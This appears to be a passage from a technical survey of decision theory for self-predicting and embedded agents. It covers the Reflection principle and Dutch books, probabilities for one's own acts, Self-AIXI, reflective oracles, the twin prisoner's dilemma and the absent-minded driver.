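Van Fraassen supported the principle with a *Dutch book argument*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. In the simplest case, an agent gives $A$ a probability of 0.8 today but is certain that tomorrow it will give $A$ a probability of 0.5. Today a bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for \$80 that pays \$100 if $A$ is true, and tomorrow the bookmaker buys the ticket back for \$50. The agent loses \$30 whether or not $A$ is true.

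If the agent only thinks it may change its mind, the bookmaker needs one more bet. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general version. Let $Q$ be the statement that $P_{next}(A)=r$. Let $n$ be the agent's present probability for $A$ given $Q$, and $d$ its present probability for $Q$. With $n=0.8$, $r=0.5$ and $d=0.5$, the agent's gains and losses are:

| | $Q$ and $A$ | $Q$ but not $A$ | Not $Q$ |
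|---|---|---|---|
| Today: bet on $A$, cancelled if $Q$ is false | +\$20 | −\$80 | \$0 |
| Today: bet on $Q$ | +\$15 | +\$15 | −\$15 |
| Tomorrow, only if $Q$ is true: bet against $A$ | −\$50 | +\$50 | – |
| Total | −\$15 | −\$15 | −\$15 |

Each bet is fair by the agent's probabilities at the time. For a ticket worth \$1, the agent's total gain is $d(r-n)$ dollars, whatever happens. If $r$ is larger than $n$, the bookmaker takes the other side of every bet. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) explains that a similar argument supports *conditionalization*, the rule that an agent should update on evidence by adopting its earlier probabilities conditional on that evidence.

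But Reflection gives bad advice to an agent that expects something to go wrong with its beliefs. Briggs collects several examples by different philosophers:

- David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, Reflection tells you to be 99 per cent sure now.
- William Talbott imagines that you are eating spaghetti but will forget it. You will remember only that you have spaghetti for dinner 10 per cent of the time. Reflection tells you to give a probability of 0.1 to the spaghetti in front of you.
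- Frank Arntzenius imagines monks who toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories with false ones of the mountains. You go by the mountains and your memories are left alone. Once you arrive, though, you will think it only 50 per cent likely that you came that way, because you would have the same memories after either journey.

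The last example shows that an agent needs reason to trust its memory, even if the memory is accurate. Briggs also describes a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a discovery but knows that most such scientists later come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. This case is less convincing, because the record of other scientists is evidence she already has.

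In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992, online 2022) concludes that rationality doesn't require Reflection. Briggs reports that Maher and Isaac Levi also argue that an agent who sees the bets coming can refuse the first one. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether the failure of the argument for Reflection should make us distrust the parallel argument for conditionalization. Christensen would reject both. He thinks conflicting beliefs at different times are no worse than a disagreement between two people. Briggs replies that planning would be impossible without some agreement between one's earlier and later selves.

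Briggs accepts the argument for conditionalization but rejects the one for Reflection, because the bets used to argue for Reflection may show only that the agent doubts itself. The spaghetti eater, for example, would lose money by buying a bet on spaghetti at dinner and selling it cheaply after forgetting the meal, but this loss doesn't make the belief at dinner irrational.

An agent should still follow Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs derives this qualified principle from the laws of probability, assuming that the agent knows its present probabilities, considers conditionalization the right way to update, and will learn exactly one of the mutually exclusive propositions $B_1, \ldots, B_k$. After learning $B_i$, the agent's probability for $A$ will be $P_{now}(A \mid B_i)$. So $P_{next}(A)=r$ means that the agent will learn one of the propositions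 for which $P_{now}(A \mid B_i)=r$. The probability of $A$ given that one of these propositions is true is an average of numbers that all equal $r$, so it is also $r$.

Van Fraassen interprets Reflection differently. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains his view that someone who states a probability is making a commitment, not just describing a state of mind. Stating a probability while expecting to abandon it is then rather like making a promise one expects to break. Van Fraassen (1995) answers critics whose examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens, and offers an argument that doesn't depend on bets. But an agent that uses $P_{next}$ to plan needs an accurate description of its later beliefs. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast because he could predict his later beliefs and didn't trust them.

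### With finite memory and time

The paradox of $G$ can keep a finite agent revising its probabilities until its time runs out. Suppose the agent stores its probabilities in hundredths and finds 0.50 in the entry for $G$. Since 0.50 is not below 0.5, $G$ is false, so the agent changes the entry to 0. This makes $G$ true, so it changes the entry to 1, which makes $G$ false again.

The agent can stop this by putting a date in the sentence. Let $G_5$ be true if and only if the entry for $G_5$ is below 0.5 at step 5. At step 5 the agent leaves the entry at 0.50. At step 6 it looks up the old entry, concludes that $G_5$ is false, and changes the entry to 0. $G_5$ stays false after the change because it depends only on the entry at step 5. Step logic avoids trouble in the same way, because the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs is always one step old. In both cases, the agent can know its past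 probabilities exactly, but not all its present ones.

Christiano and his co-authors assign probabilities to infinitely many sentences, so no finite agent could store all the probabilities. A rough version of their principle is still useful. The agent could treat each of its present probabilities as known to within 0.01, an error too small to affect most decisions.

An advantage of logical induction is that each day's prices take only a finite calculation. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses resources inefficiently and that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they appear. They also prove that a logical inductor still meets the definition if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An agent that lasts a million days could therefore have absurd beliefs about itself every day and still count as a logical inductor,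 provided that its program would have done better if it had kept running.

The qualified form of Reflection applies to finite agents, but its condition is hard for them to meet because they can rarely be certain that they won't forget something or make a mistake. Briggs proves that an agent that is nearly certain of updating correctly should come close to obeying Reflection. It may also be possible to weaken the assumption of perfect self-knowledge. *Reflection and conditionalization* (van Fraassen 2023) discusses Rescorla's work on Reflection, which makes weaker assumptions about how well agents know their own beliefs.

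A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Briggs's own formula, shows how an agent might allow for its faults. Suppose it now gives $A$ a probability of 0.2 and considers what to think if tomorrow's probability turns out to be 0.9. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that such a high number would come from a fault that has nothing to do with $A$. Its probability for $A$, given that it will believe $A$ to degree 0.9, should then be

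$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83.$$

If the agent is certain of the fault, as with the drug LSQ, the same calculation leaves its present probability at 0.2. The agent needs only an estimate of how often its later beliefs go wrong, which takes much less memory than a model of how it will form them.

An agent that expects to forget something can also record it. The spaghetti eater, for example, could write down what was for dinner. If the note survives and the later self trusts it, tomorrow's probability will be close to today's.

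## Assigning probabilities to one's own actions

The three-day agent assigns probabilities to signals, its past actions and what it will do tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also assign a probability, such as 70 per cent, to $A_{now}=1$ while it is still choosing.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent cannot rationally assign probabilities to the actions it is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended the same view at length, and it became known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. The thesis applies only to an agent's own options while it deliberates, so other people may still assign probabilities to what the agent will do, and so may the agent before or after deliberating. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek sets out the main arguments for the thesis and rejects all of them.

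### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's argument from betting has four steps:

1. An agent that gives a statement probability $p$ considers $p$ dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays \$1 if the statement is true.
2. If the statement is about the agent's own act, the ticket's appeal depends only on what the agent would gain by buying it and then performing the act.
3. That gain is the prize minus the price, which can be the same at very different odds.
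4. So no price is the fair one, and the agent has no probability for its act.

Suppose you prefer white wine to red, and the difference is worth \$5 to you. You would buy a ticket that costs \$1 and pays \$10 if you choose red, and then drink red, because the \$9 profit exceeds \$5. You would buy a \$90 ticket that pays \$99 for the same reason. But you would refuse a 10-cent ticket that pays \$1, although it has the same odds as the \$1 ticket, because the profit is only 90 cents. Your bets therefore measure how much you prefer white wine, not how likely you are to drink it.

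Levi has a similar argument. If an agent prefers one of two options, it can pay anything up to \$1 for a ticket that pays \$1 if it chooses that option, then choose the option and collect. Its fair prices are therefore 1 for the option it prefers and 0 for the other, whatever it believed beforehand.

Hájek replies that probabilities aren't betting prices. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less certain if he had a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so, because he would lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice likewise changes the probability it is supposed to measure. He also points out that Spohn's argument makes no use of deliberation, so it would equally rule out probabilities for what you will do next week, which supporters of the thesis allow. These replies seem right. Such a probability could exist even though, as the argument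 shows, bets are a bad way to measure it.

### Whether the probability has any use

In his best-known argument, which doesn't depend on bets, Levi assumes that an option is available to an agent only if the agent thinks it might take that option. He also assumes that an agent with probabilities for its options must be certain that it will choose rationally. Such an agent gives probability 0 to every option that the principles of rational choice rule out, which makes those options unavailable. The principles then have nothing left to rule out, so they can't guide the agent. On day 1 of the example, picking 0 is worth 8.76 points and picking 1 is worth 7.3. An agent certain that it will pick the better act would have only that act available, so the advice to pick it would rule nothing out.

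Hájek disputes nearly every step. He replies that you are able to order white wine even when you are certain that you will order red, that a rational agent can doubt its own rationality, and that an agent can be certain it will choose the best act without knowing which act that is. The last reply is especially strong for a bounded agent. Until it finishes the calculation that yields 8.76 and 7.3, it can be certain of picking the better act and still give each act a probability of one half, because it has ordinary logical uncertainty about which act is better. Hájek adds that an ideal agent that saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate.

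Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts have no role in decision making. An agent takes the act it likes best, however likely it considers that act, so a model of its decision can leave the probability out. But some decision theories use these probabilities. Evidential decision theory, for example, needs the probability of a hidden state given an act, which is usually defined by dividing by the probability of the act.

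A causal agent may be committed to such a probability too. In the earlier example, the agent considered it equally likely that it was a follower or a repeater, where a repeater tosses a coin for its first action. The signal is 0, so a follower picks 0 and a repeater does so half the time. It follows that

$$P(\text{follower}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,P(A_{now}=0).$$

If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to being a follower, it must assign probability 3/4 to picking 0. If it changes either probability, it must change the other too.

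In 1990 Brian Skyrms proposed a theory in which deliberation consists largely of revising such probabilities. The agent starts with a probability for each option and uses them to calculate expected utilities. It raises the probability of any option that looks better than its present mixture, recalculates, and continues until the probabilities settle. We can apply this to the follower and repeater example, as an illustration. Let $x$ be the probability of picking 0. For a causal agent, the two acts are worth

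$$\text{pick 0: } 4.8 + 2.64x, \qquad \text{pick 1: } 7.2 - 0.027x.$$

At $x=0.75$, picking 1 looks better, so the agent lowers $x$. A lower $x$ makes the agent less likely to be a follower, which makes picking 1 look even better, and this continues until $x$ reaches 0. But if the agent first notices a strong inclination towards 0 that raises $x$ above 0.9, $x$ keeps rising instead and the agent ends up picking 0.

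The agent's probability for its own action affects its choice here, though perhaps it shouldn't. James Joyce, who also models intentions as partial beliefs, considers it a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. An agent following Skyrms's procedure does something close to this. Its inclination affects its choice only as evidence about which program it is running, but two agents with the same payoffs can still choose differently because one was already leaning towards 0.

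### What is left of the thesis

Huw Price has argued that a deliberating agent has, from its own point of view, no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek answers that its past choices and those of similar people are evidence, and that it may also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Following Joyce, he suggests that the agent's own will gives it better evidence than an observer has, so it would be strange if only the observer could assign a probability to the agent's choice.

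Refusing to assign a probability to an act also prevents an agent from assigning probabilities to some other events. If Hájek is certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then any probability he assigns to her worrying is also a probability for his going. Likewise, an agent that accepts the copy axiom $A_{now}=C$ couldn't assign a probability to its copy's action until it had made its own choice.

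Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a more limited version of the thesis. They don't find gaps in an agent's beliefs alarming, because any agent that takes time to update will have them. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, and she hasn't reached a new figure yet. They argue that deliberation is also a kind of updating, so a gap in an agent's beliefs about its own choice is no more surprising than the gap in Miss Marple's.

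Whether there has to be a gap depends partly on how the agent works. Liu and Price imagine a robot that decides by tossing a small coin inside its head. This robot can consider the likely result while the coin is in the air. A second robot has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that. It can't consider anything until the processor is back in place.

Liu and Price's main argument applies to both kinds of agent and comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. You normally answer the question of whether you believe it will rain by thinking about the weather, not by studying yourself, and the question of what you will do by deciding. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you want toast and whether you expect to order it. If you are still deciding, both questions have the same answer, which you reach by considering whether to have toast. Evidence about how often you have ordered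 toast before answers a different question, about you as an object of study. Liu and Price conclude that an agent can't form a probability for its act from such evidence while it is making up its mind, as long as deliberating means taking responsibility for the answer.

This still allows for many kinds of probabilities about the agent's actions. The agent may keep a record of what it expected earlier, carry a phone that predicts its choices, or have a partly formed intention that it describes as a probability. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price argue that their disagreement with Joyce is largely about words such as "belief" and "intention".

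For a bounded agent, the dispute then becomes a question of design. The agent can store the sentence "yesterday I gave $A_{now}=1$ a probability of 0.7", or run a predictor alongside its deliberation. But it shouldn't replace comparing the acts with forecasting them, because an agent that simply did what it predicted would no longer be choosing.

### When an act has probability zero

An evidential agent can't assign probability zero to any of its acts, because the usual formula for conditional probability, $P(s \mid a) = P(s \text{ and } a)/P(a)$, would then divide by zero.

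One repair is to keep every probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent gives nonzero probability to every finite sequence of actions and observations. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough. But the agent's expectations about an unlikely act then depend on whichever unlikely hypotheses allow for it. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it works properly and will take \$5. On its only other hypothesis, damaged circuits make it take \$5 or \$10 at random and stop it from receiving any money. If it supposes that it takes \$10, it concludes that it is damaged and expects nothing, so it takes the \$5. The division is now well defined, but the agent makes the same mistake as the one that relied on a spurious proof.

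The agent could instead gather real evidence by occasionally taking each act, say 1 per cent of the time. On day 1 of the three-day example, picking the worse act loses 1.46 points, so this policy would lose about 0.015 points a game on average. The policy is much worse if one of the acts is fatal.

Hájek prefers to treat $P(s \mid a)$ as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, which lets it have a value even if $P(a)$ is zero or undefined. But the agent's other probabilities no longer determine that value, so something else must supply it, such as a motor axiom stating what each act would bring about. Causal decision theory avoids dividing by $P(a)$, but then the agent learns nothing about its copies from its own act.

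### Learning to predict oneself

An agent can also get probabilities for its actions by observing what it does, much as people learn that they are grumpy in the morning. It doesn't need a copy of its source code or hand-written axioms about itself.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, develop this idea into an agent called Self-AIXI. Ordinary AIXI works out a complete plan for its future at every step, then starts again after the next observation. Self-AIXI replaces most of the planning with prediction. It has a set of possible policies, each with a weight $\omega$, and predicts its own next action after history $h$ by their weighted average:

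$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

After each action it applies Bayes' rule to the weights, so policies that predicted the action gain weight. A separate mixture, $\xi$, predicts what the environment will do. The agent then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the total reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Future rewards count for less the further away they are.

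The agent optimises only its present action. But each chosen action is at least as good as what $\zeta$ predicted, and it becomes part of the history that $\zeta$ learns from. The agent gradually learns to predict that it will keep making such improvements, so its forecasts include their benefits.

The main theorem compares the agent with AIXI. Let $V^*_\xi$ be the highest value any policy could achieve by the agent's own beliefs about the environment, and $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ the value of the policy it actually follows. For every environment $\mu$ in its set of hypotheses,

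$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\xi(h) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\big] \to 0$$

as the history grows longer. The proof uses the fact that accurate self-prediction leaves little to improve. Once $\zeta$ predicts the agent's behaviour well, the chosen action is hardly better than the predicted one. A policy that no change to a single action could improve, at any point, is already optimal.

The theorem has two conditions, neither easy to meet. One is that the agent's own policy must be among the policies it considers. Suppose the three-day agent considers only "repeat" and "follow the signal". On day 2, if it picked 0 the day before and now sees 1, it will switch, which rules out "repeat". In another game, if it picked 1 and now sees 0, it will stay with 1, which rules out "follow the signal". After both games, the agent has no hypothesis left to update by Bayes' rule. Adding the policy "choose optimally"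 would fix this example. In general, though, adding a hypothesis changes the agent's predictions and therefore its policy, which may then differ from the one added. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable set of policies to later work.

The other condition, which they call being *sensible off-policy*, limits how badly the agent expects to behave after actions it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which the condition fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10 points, drowning loses 100, and the agent is 90 per cent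 sure that it would swim. Jumping in is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. Ordinary AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan.

Catt and colleagues also tested a computable approximation of Self-AIXI against a similar approximation of AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two. These experiments support the idea that self-prediction can replace some planning, but they don't test whether the theorem's conditions hold.

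### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI uses its actions to update only its beliefs about its own policy, and its observations to update only its beliefs about the environment. It therefore can't learn anything about a copy of itself in its environment by considering what it will do.

Wyeth instead uses one probability distribution for the whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent picks the action after which it expects the most reward, and predicts all its later actions the same way it predicts everything else. This helps when something might interfere with its choices. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts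 its actions can learn to stay out. The same lack of trust in its later self also keeps the swimmer on the island. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind may be unavoidable.

Ideally, an agent that strongly expects to keep choosing well would do nearly as well as possible, but whether it does is still an open question. Wyeth offers a proof for predictable environments but has since noted that the proof is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

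Meulemans and colleagues give the most developed version of joint prediction. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ is a universe that contains both the agent and its environment, and has a weight $w(\lambda)$. When the agent considers an action $a$ after history $h$, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in:

$$w(\lambda \mid h,a) = \frac{w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'} w(\lambda' \mid h)\,\lambda'(a \mid h)}.$$

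The agent uses the new weights to predict the next observation and reward, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. This makes it an evidential agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The difference is clearest when the agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The illustrative weights below are for an agent that is sure its copy will act as it does and for one that treats the two choices as independent.

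| Universe | Weight if the choices must match | Weight if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent cooperates, twin defects | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agent defects, twin cooperates | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both defect | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Expected reward for cooperating | 2 | 1 |
| Expected reward for defecting | 1 | 2 |

Both agents start by giving their twin a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. But when the agent with matching choices supposes that it cooperates, the only universe left is the one where both cooperate. It therefore cooperates and gets 2. The other agent learns nothing about its twin from its own act, so it defects.

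If an agent divides its belief between these two views, giving probability $k$ to the view that the choices must match, then the agent's probability that its twin will match either act is $(1+k)/2$. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if that probability is above 3/4, so $k$ must be above 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a universe links a policy $\pi$ to an environment $\nu$ by

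$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

For the universe where both cooperate, $S$ is $\log_2(\tfrac12/\tfrac14)$, or 1 bit, if the choices must match, and 0 if they are independent. If $S$ is 0 for every universe, the agent provably behaves just like one that leaves itself out of the world.

They also argue that an agent should expect such links, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. They prove that a prior that favours short descriptions always links policies and environments to some extent. The proof doesn't guarantee that the link is strong enough for cooperation, which in this game requires $k$ to be above 1/2.

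### Convergence when the true universe is a hypothesis

To learn reliably, the agent has to give positive weight to the universe it is really in, which Meulemans and colleagues call having a *grain of truth*. They show that the agent's predictions then approach those of the true universe with probability 1, even if other agents in it are learning and changing. The agent's total expected prediction error over any number of steps is at most $-\log w(\lambda)$, where $w(\lambda)$ is the initial weight of the true universe $\lambda$. For example, if that weight is 1/1,024, the total expected error is at most 10 bits.

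The condition is more demanding than it sounds because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its weights. Changing the weights can therefore change which universe is the true one. The same circularity arises when two agents try to predict each other. If one adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own policy may change, and the other then needs a new hypothesis as well.

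Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for everyone, agents of this kind playing a repeated game come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Under further conditions, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the policies are also best given the real similarities between the agents. A Nash equilibrium is defined by what would happen if one player alone changed its policy. Cooperation between twins can be stable in an embedded equilibrium because each agent can allow for the possibility that similar agents would change too.

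But a subjective equilibrium doesn't have to be cooperative. Imagine twins who always defect, each believing that the other would defect whatever it did. Each therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both defect, and each correctly predicts the other's behaviour. Since neither cooperates, neither sees evidence against its false belief about what would happen if it did. This is a subjective equilibrium by definition, and it has the same kind of problem as the swimmer's case, because an agent's predictions can be accurate about what it does and still be wrong about what it never tries.

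### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth condition requires a set of hypotheses that includes the agent itself. The set of computable universes doesn't meet this condition, because AIXI and its relatives aren't computable. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it can't answer every question about programs that use it.

A *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, gets around this by sometimes answering at random. One can ask it whether a program $T$, which may itself use the oracle, returns 1 with a probability above $q$. For a program that always returns 0 or 1, the rules are:

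- If the probability is above $q$, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below $q$, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with whatever probabilities are needed.

Suppose a program $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Always answering yes would make $T$ always return 0, and always answering no would make it always return 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, and $T$ returns 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. A random answer is allowed only when the probability equals the threshold in the query, as it does here. If the threshold were 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

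Other programs can still learn a lot about $T$ from the oracle. If a program queries whether $T$ returns 1 with a probability above 0.4, the oracle always answers yes, and if the threshold is 0.6, it always answers no. The only thing a program cannot learn this way is the result of a particular run. In this respect $T$ is much like the sentence $G$, to which a reflective agent had to assign a probability of exactly 1/2.

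An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. Suppose it has scaled their expected values, $Q(0)$ and $Q(1)$, to lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + Q(1) - Q(0)}{2}$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. In the three-day example, dividing the values by 12 gives 0.73 for picking 0 and about 0.61 for picking 1. The program would return 1 with a probability of about 0.44, so the oracle answers no and the agent picks 0. If the acts were equally good, the oracle could choose at random. The agent's whole decision procedure is now a program that uses the oracle. If its hypotheses include all such programs, they include the agent.

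Wyeth uses this to give Self-AIXI a set of policies that contains its own, which it had lacked. With reflective oracles, the separate beliefs of Self-AIXI and the joint beliefs of Wyeth's agent are also closely related. Each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does, so enough evidence can lead either agent towards the other's view. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to solve the problem for their own agents. They prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can use.

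None of these constructions could run on a real computer, because no program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right values. But in general nobody can tell when the guesses have stopped changing. A bounded agent has to act on the latest guess when its deadline arrives, and that guess may be badly wrong.

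### Self-prediction with finite memory

Bill Hibbard proposed a finite alternative in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014). His agent labels each step in its history with the value that followed, learns a finite program that predicts these labels, and takes the action with the highest predicted value, without calculating what it will choose at each later step. In the three-day example, it would learn from earlier games what total score usually follows picking 0 or 1 on the first day. It wouldn't need a separate model of its later selves, because those scores already reflect the choices made on later days. Hibbard designed this method for agents that may gain resources over time and so can't assume they will keep making decisions in the same way.

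Researchers agree less about how much the theory of unlimited agents can teach us about limited ones. Soares used the Heating Up game, in which a box destroys its prizes if the agent computes for too long, to argue that AIXI can't understand itself as a physical machine. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled which calculations its hardware ran would learn from experience that some of them produce heat. If it didn't control them, the game would be partly unfair, though the agent could still learn to predict the heat. That is a reasonable answer for an agent that has met similar boxes before, but not for one that has only a single chance. Wyeth also no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with bounded reasoning, because an agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide how to use its time and doesn't need a calculator or a scratchpad.

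A very simple self-predictor can still be useful. The three-day agent should pick 1 on the first day if the probability that its later selves will repeat is above 0.4. As an illustration, suppose it keeps two counters, one for the games in which they repeated and one for the games in which they followed the signal. After $r$ games of repeating and $s$ of following, it can estimate the probability that they will repeat as

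$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

With 2 games of repeating and 6 of following, this is 0.3, so the agent picks 0. Two counters that go up to 1,000 take only 20 bits of memory, but the agent has to trust them, so it still relies on a memory axiom.

Suppose someone changes the agent's program so that it always repeats. An agent that reads its own source code can discover this before the next game, but the agent with the counters has to play 2 more games before its estimate rises above 0.4. If it had started with 20 games of repeating and 60 of following, it would need 20 more games.

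## Agents that forget which decision they are facing

The three-day agent keeps the day number in its memory, so it always knows which decision $A_{now}$ refers to. An agent with less memory may face two decisions that it cannot tell apart. It then uses $A_{now}$ for both, so whatever it concludes about $A_{now}$ applies to both. Game theorists say that an agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once had.

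*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example, the *absent-minded driver*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get there he must leave the highway at the second junction, which is worth 4 points. Exiting at the first takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he never exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in advance.

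An agent can lose track of which decision it is facing without a lapse of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver at the 17th junction might picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out which one he has reached. In the two-junction problem, one bit of memory would get him home every time, but they don't let him use notes or other aids.

### The best plan

If the driver has to choose one action for every junction, exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, drawing afresh each time, his average payoff is

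$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope, $4-6p$, is zero at $p=2/3$, where the payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would give 1.25.

Following earlier work by Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choices can beat every fixed plan only if the agent can face a decision twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give a practical example in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A recommendation program runs on many phones that are out of contact for a day. If the program always makes the same choice, every user sees the same content and the designers learn very little.

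### Changing the plan at a junction

Suppose the driver sets out with the best plan and comes to a junction. He passes the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so the probability that he is at the first is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+2/3} = 0.6.$$

He now reconsiders, supposing that he will continue with a new probability $p$ here and at any later junction. If he is at the first junction, this is worth $4p-3p^2$. If he is at the second, it is worth $4-3p$. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.6, the expected value is

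$$0.6(4p-3p^2) + 0.4(4-3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=1/3$. The driver expects 1.8 from changing his plan and only 1.6 from keeping it. Yet he has learned nothing new, because he was certain in the bar that he would reach a junction. If he makes this change at every junction, he gets an average of 1 instead of 4/3.

The same thing happens without random choices. A driver who plans to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting seems to be worth 2 and continuing only 1. But if he plans to exit, he must be at the first junction, where he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein found only one plan that the driver would not revise in this way, which is to continue with probability 4/9. That plan is worth about 1.19.

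One mistake in the revision is using the figure of 0.6, which comes from the plan the driver is giving up. Commenters on Dai's LessWrong post about the problem, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, recalculated with $\alpha = 1/(1+p)$. The expected value becomes $(8p-6p^2)/(1+p)$, which is highest when $p$ is about 0.53. That still isn't the best plan, because the formula counts a trip through both junctions twice, although the driver gets only one payoff for it.

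Even a person who makes no decisions can face part of this problem. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each junction. Before the trip, a passenger should put the chance that the car will pass both junctions at 25 per cent. When the passenger reaches a junction and can't tell which one it is, the same counting method gives 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 33 per cent. The probability rises because longer trips contain more junctions.

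### My action here and my action there

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the paper that Dai's post discusses, deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view, the driver at a junction controls only what he does there. He has to take his action at the other junction as given, though he knows that he reasons in the same way at both. Suppose he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. His options here are then worth

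$$\text{exit: } 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6,$$
$$\text{continue: } 0.6\left(\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1\right) + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6.$$

Since they are equal, he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same solution and prove that the best plan always passes this test.

In the language of basic symbols, this solution replaces $A_{now}$ with two symbols, $A_{here}$ and $A_{there}$. If the driver is at the first junction, $A_{there}$ is what he would do next, and if he is at the second, it is what he has already done. Let $x$ be the probability that he continues here and $y$ the probability that he continues there. Since the chance of reaching the second junction depends on $y$, the expected value at a junction is

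$$V(x,y) = \frac{x(4-3y) + y(4-3x)}{1+y} = \frac{4x+4y-6xy}{1+y}.$$

Raising $x$ helps if $y$ is below 2/3 and hurts if $y$ is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every value of $x$ is equally good, so the driver still has no reason to choose $x=2/3$. He needs a further axiom,

$$x = y,$$

which states that he follows the same policy in both places. The only pair of values that satisfies the axiom and leaves him nothing to improve is $x=y=2/3$. The axiom equates his policies and not his actions. He gets home only if his actions differ.

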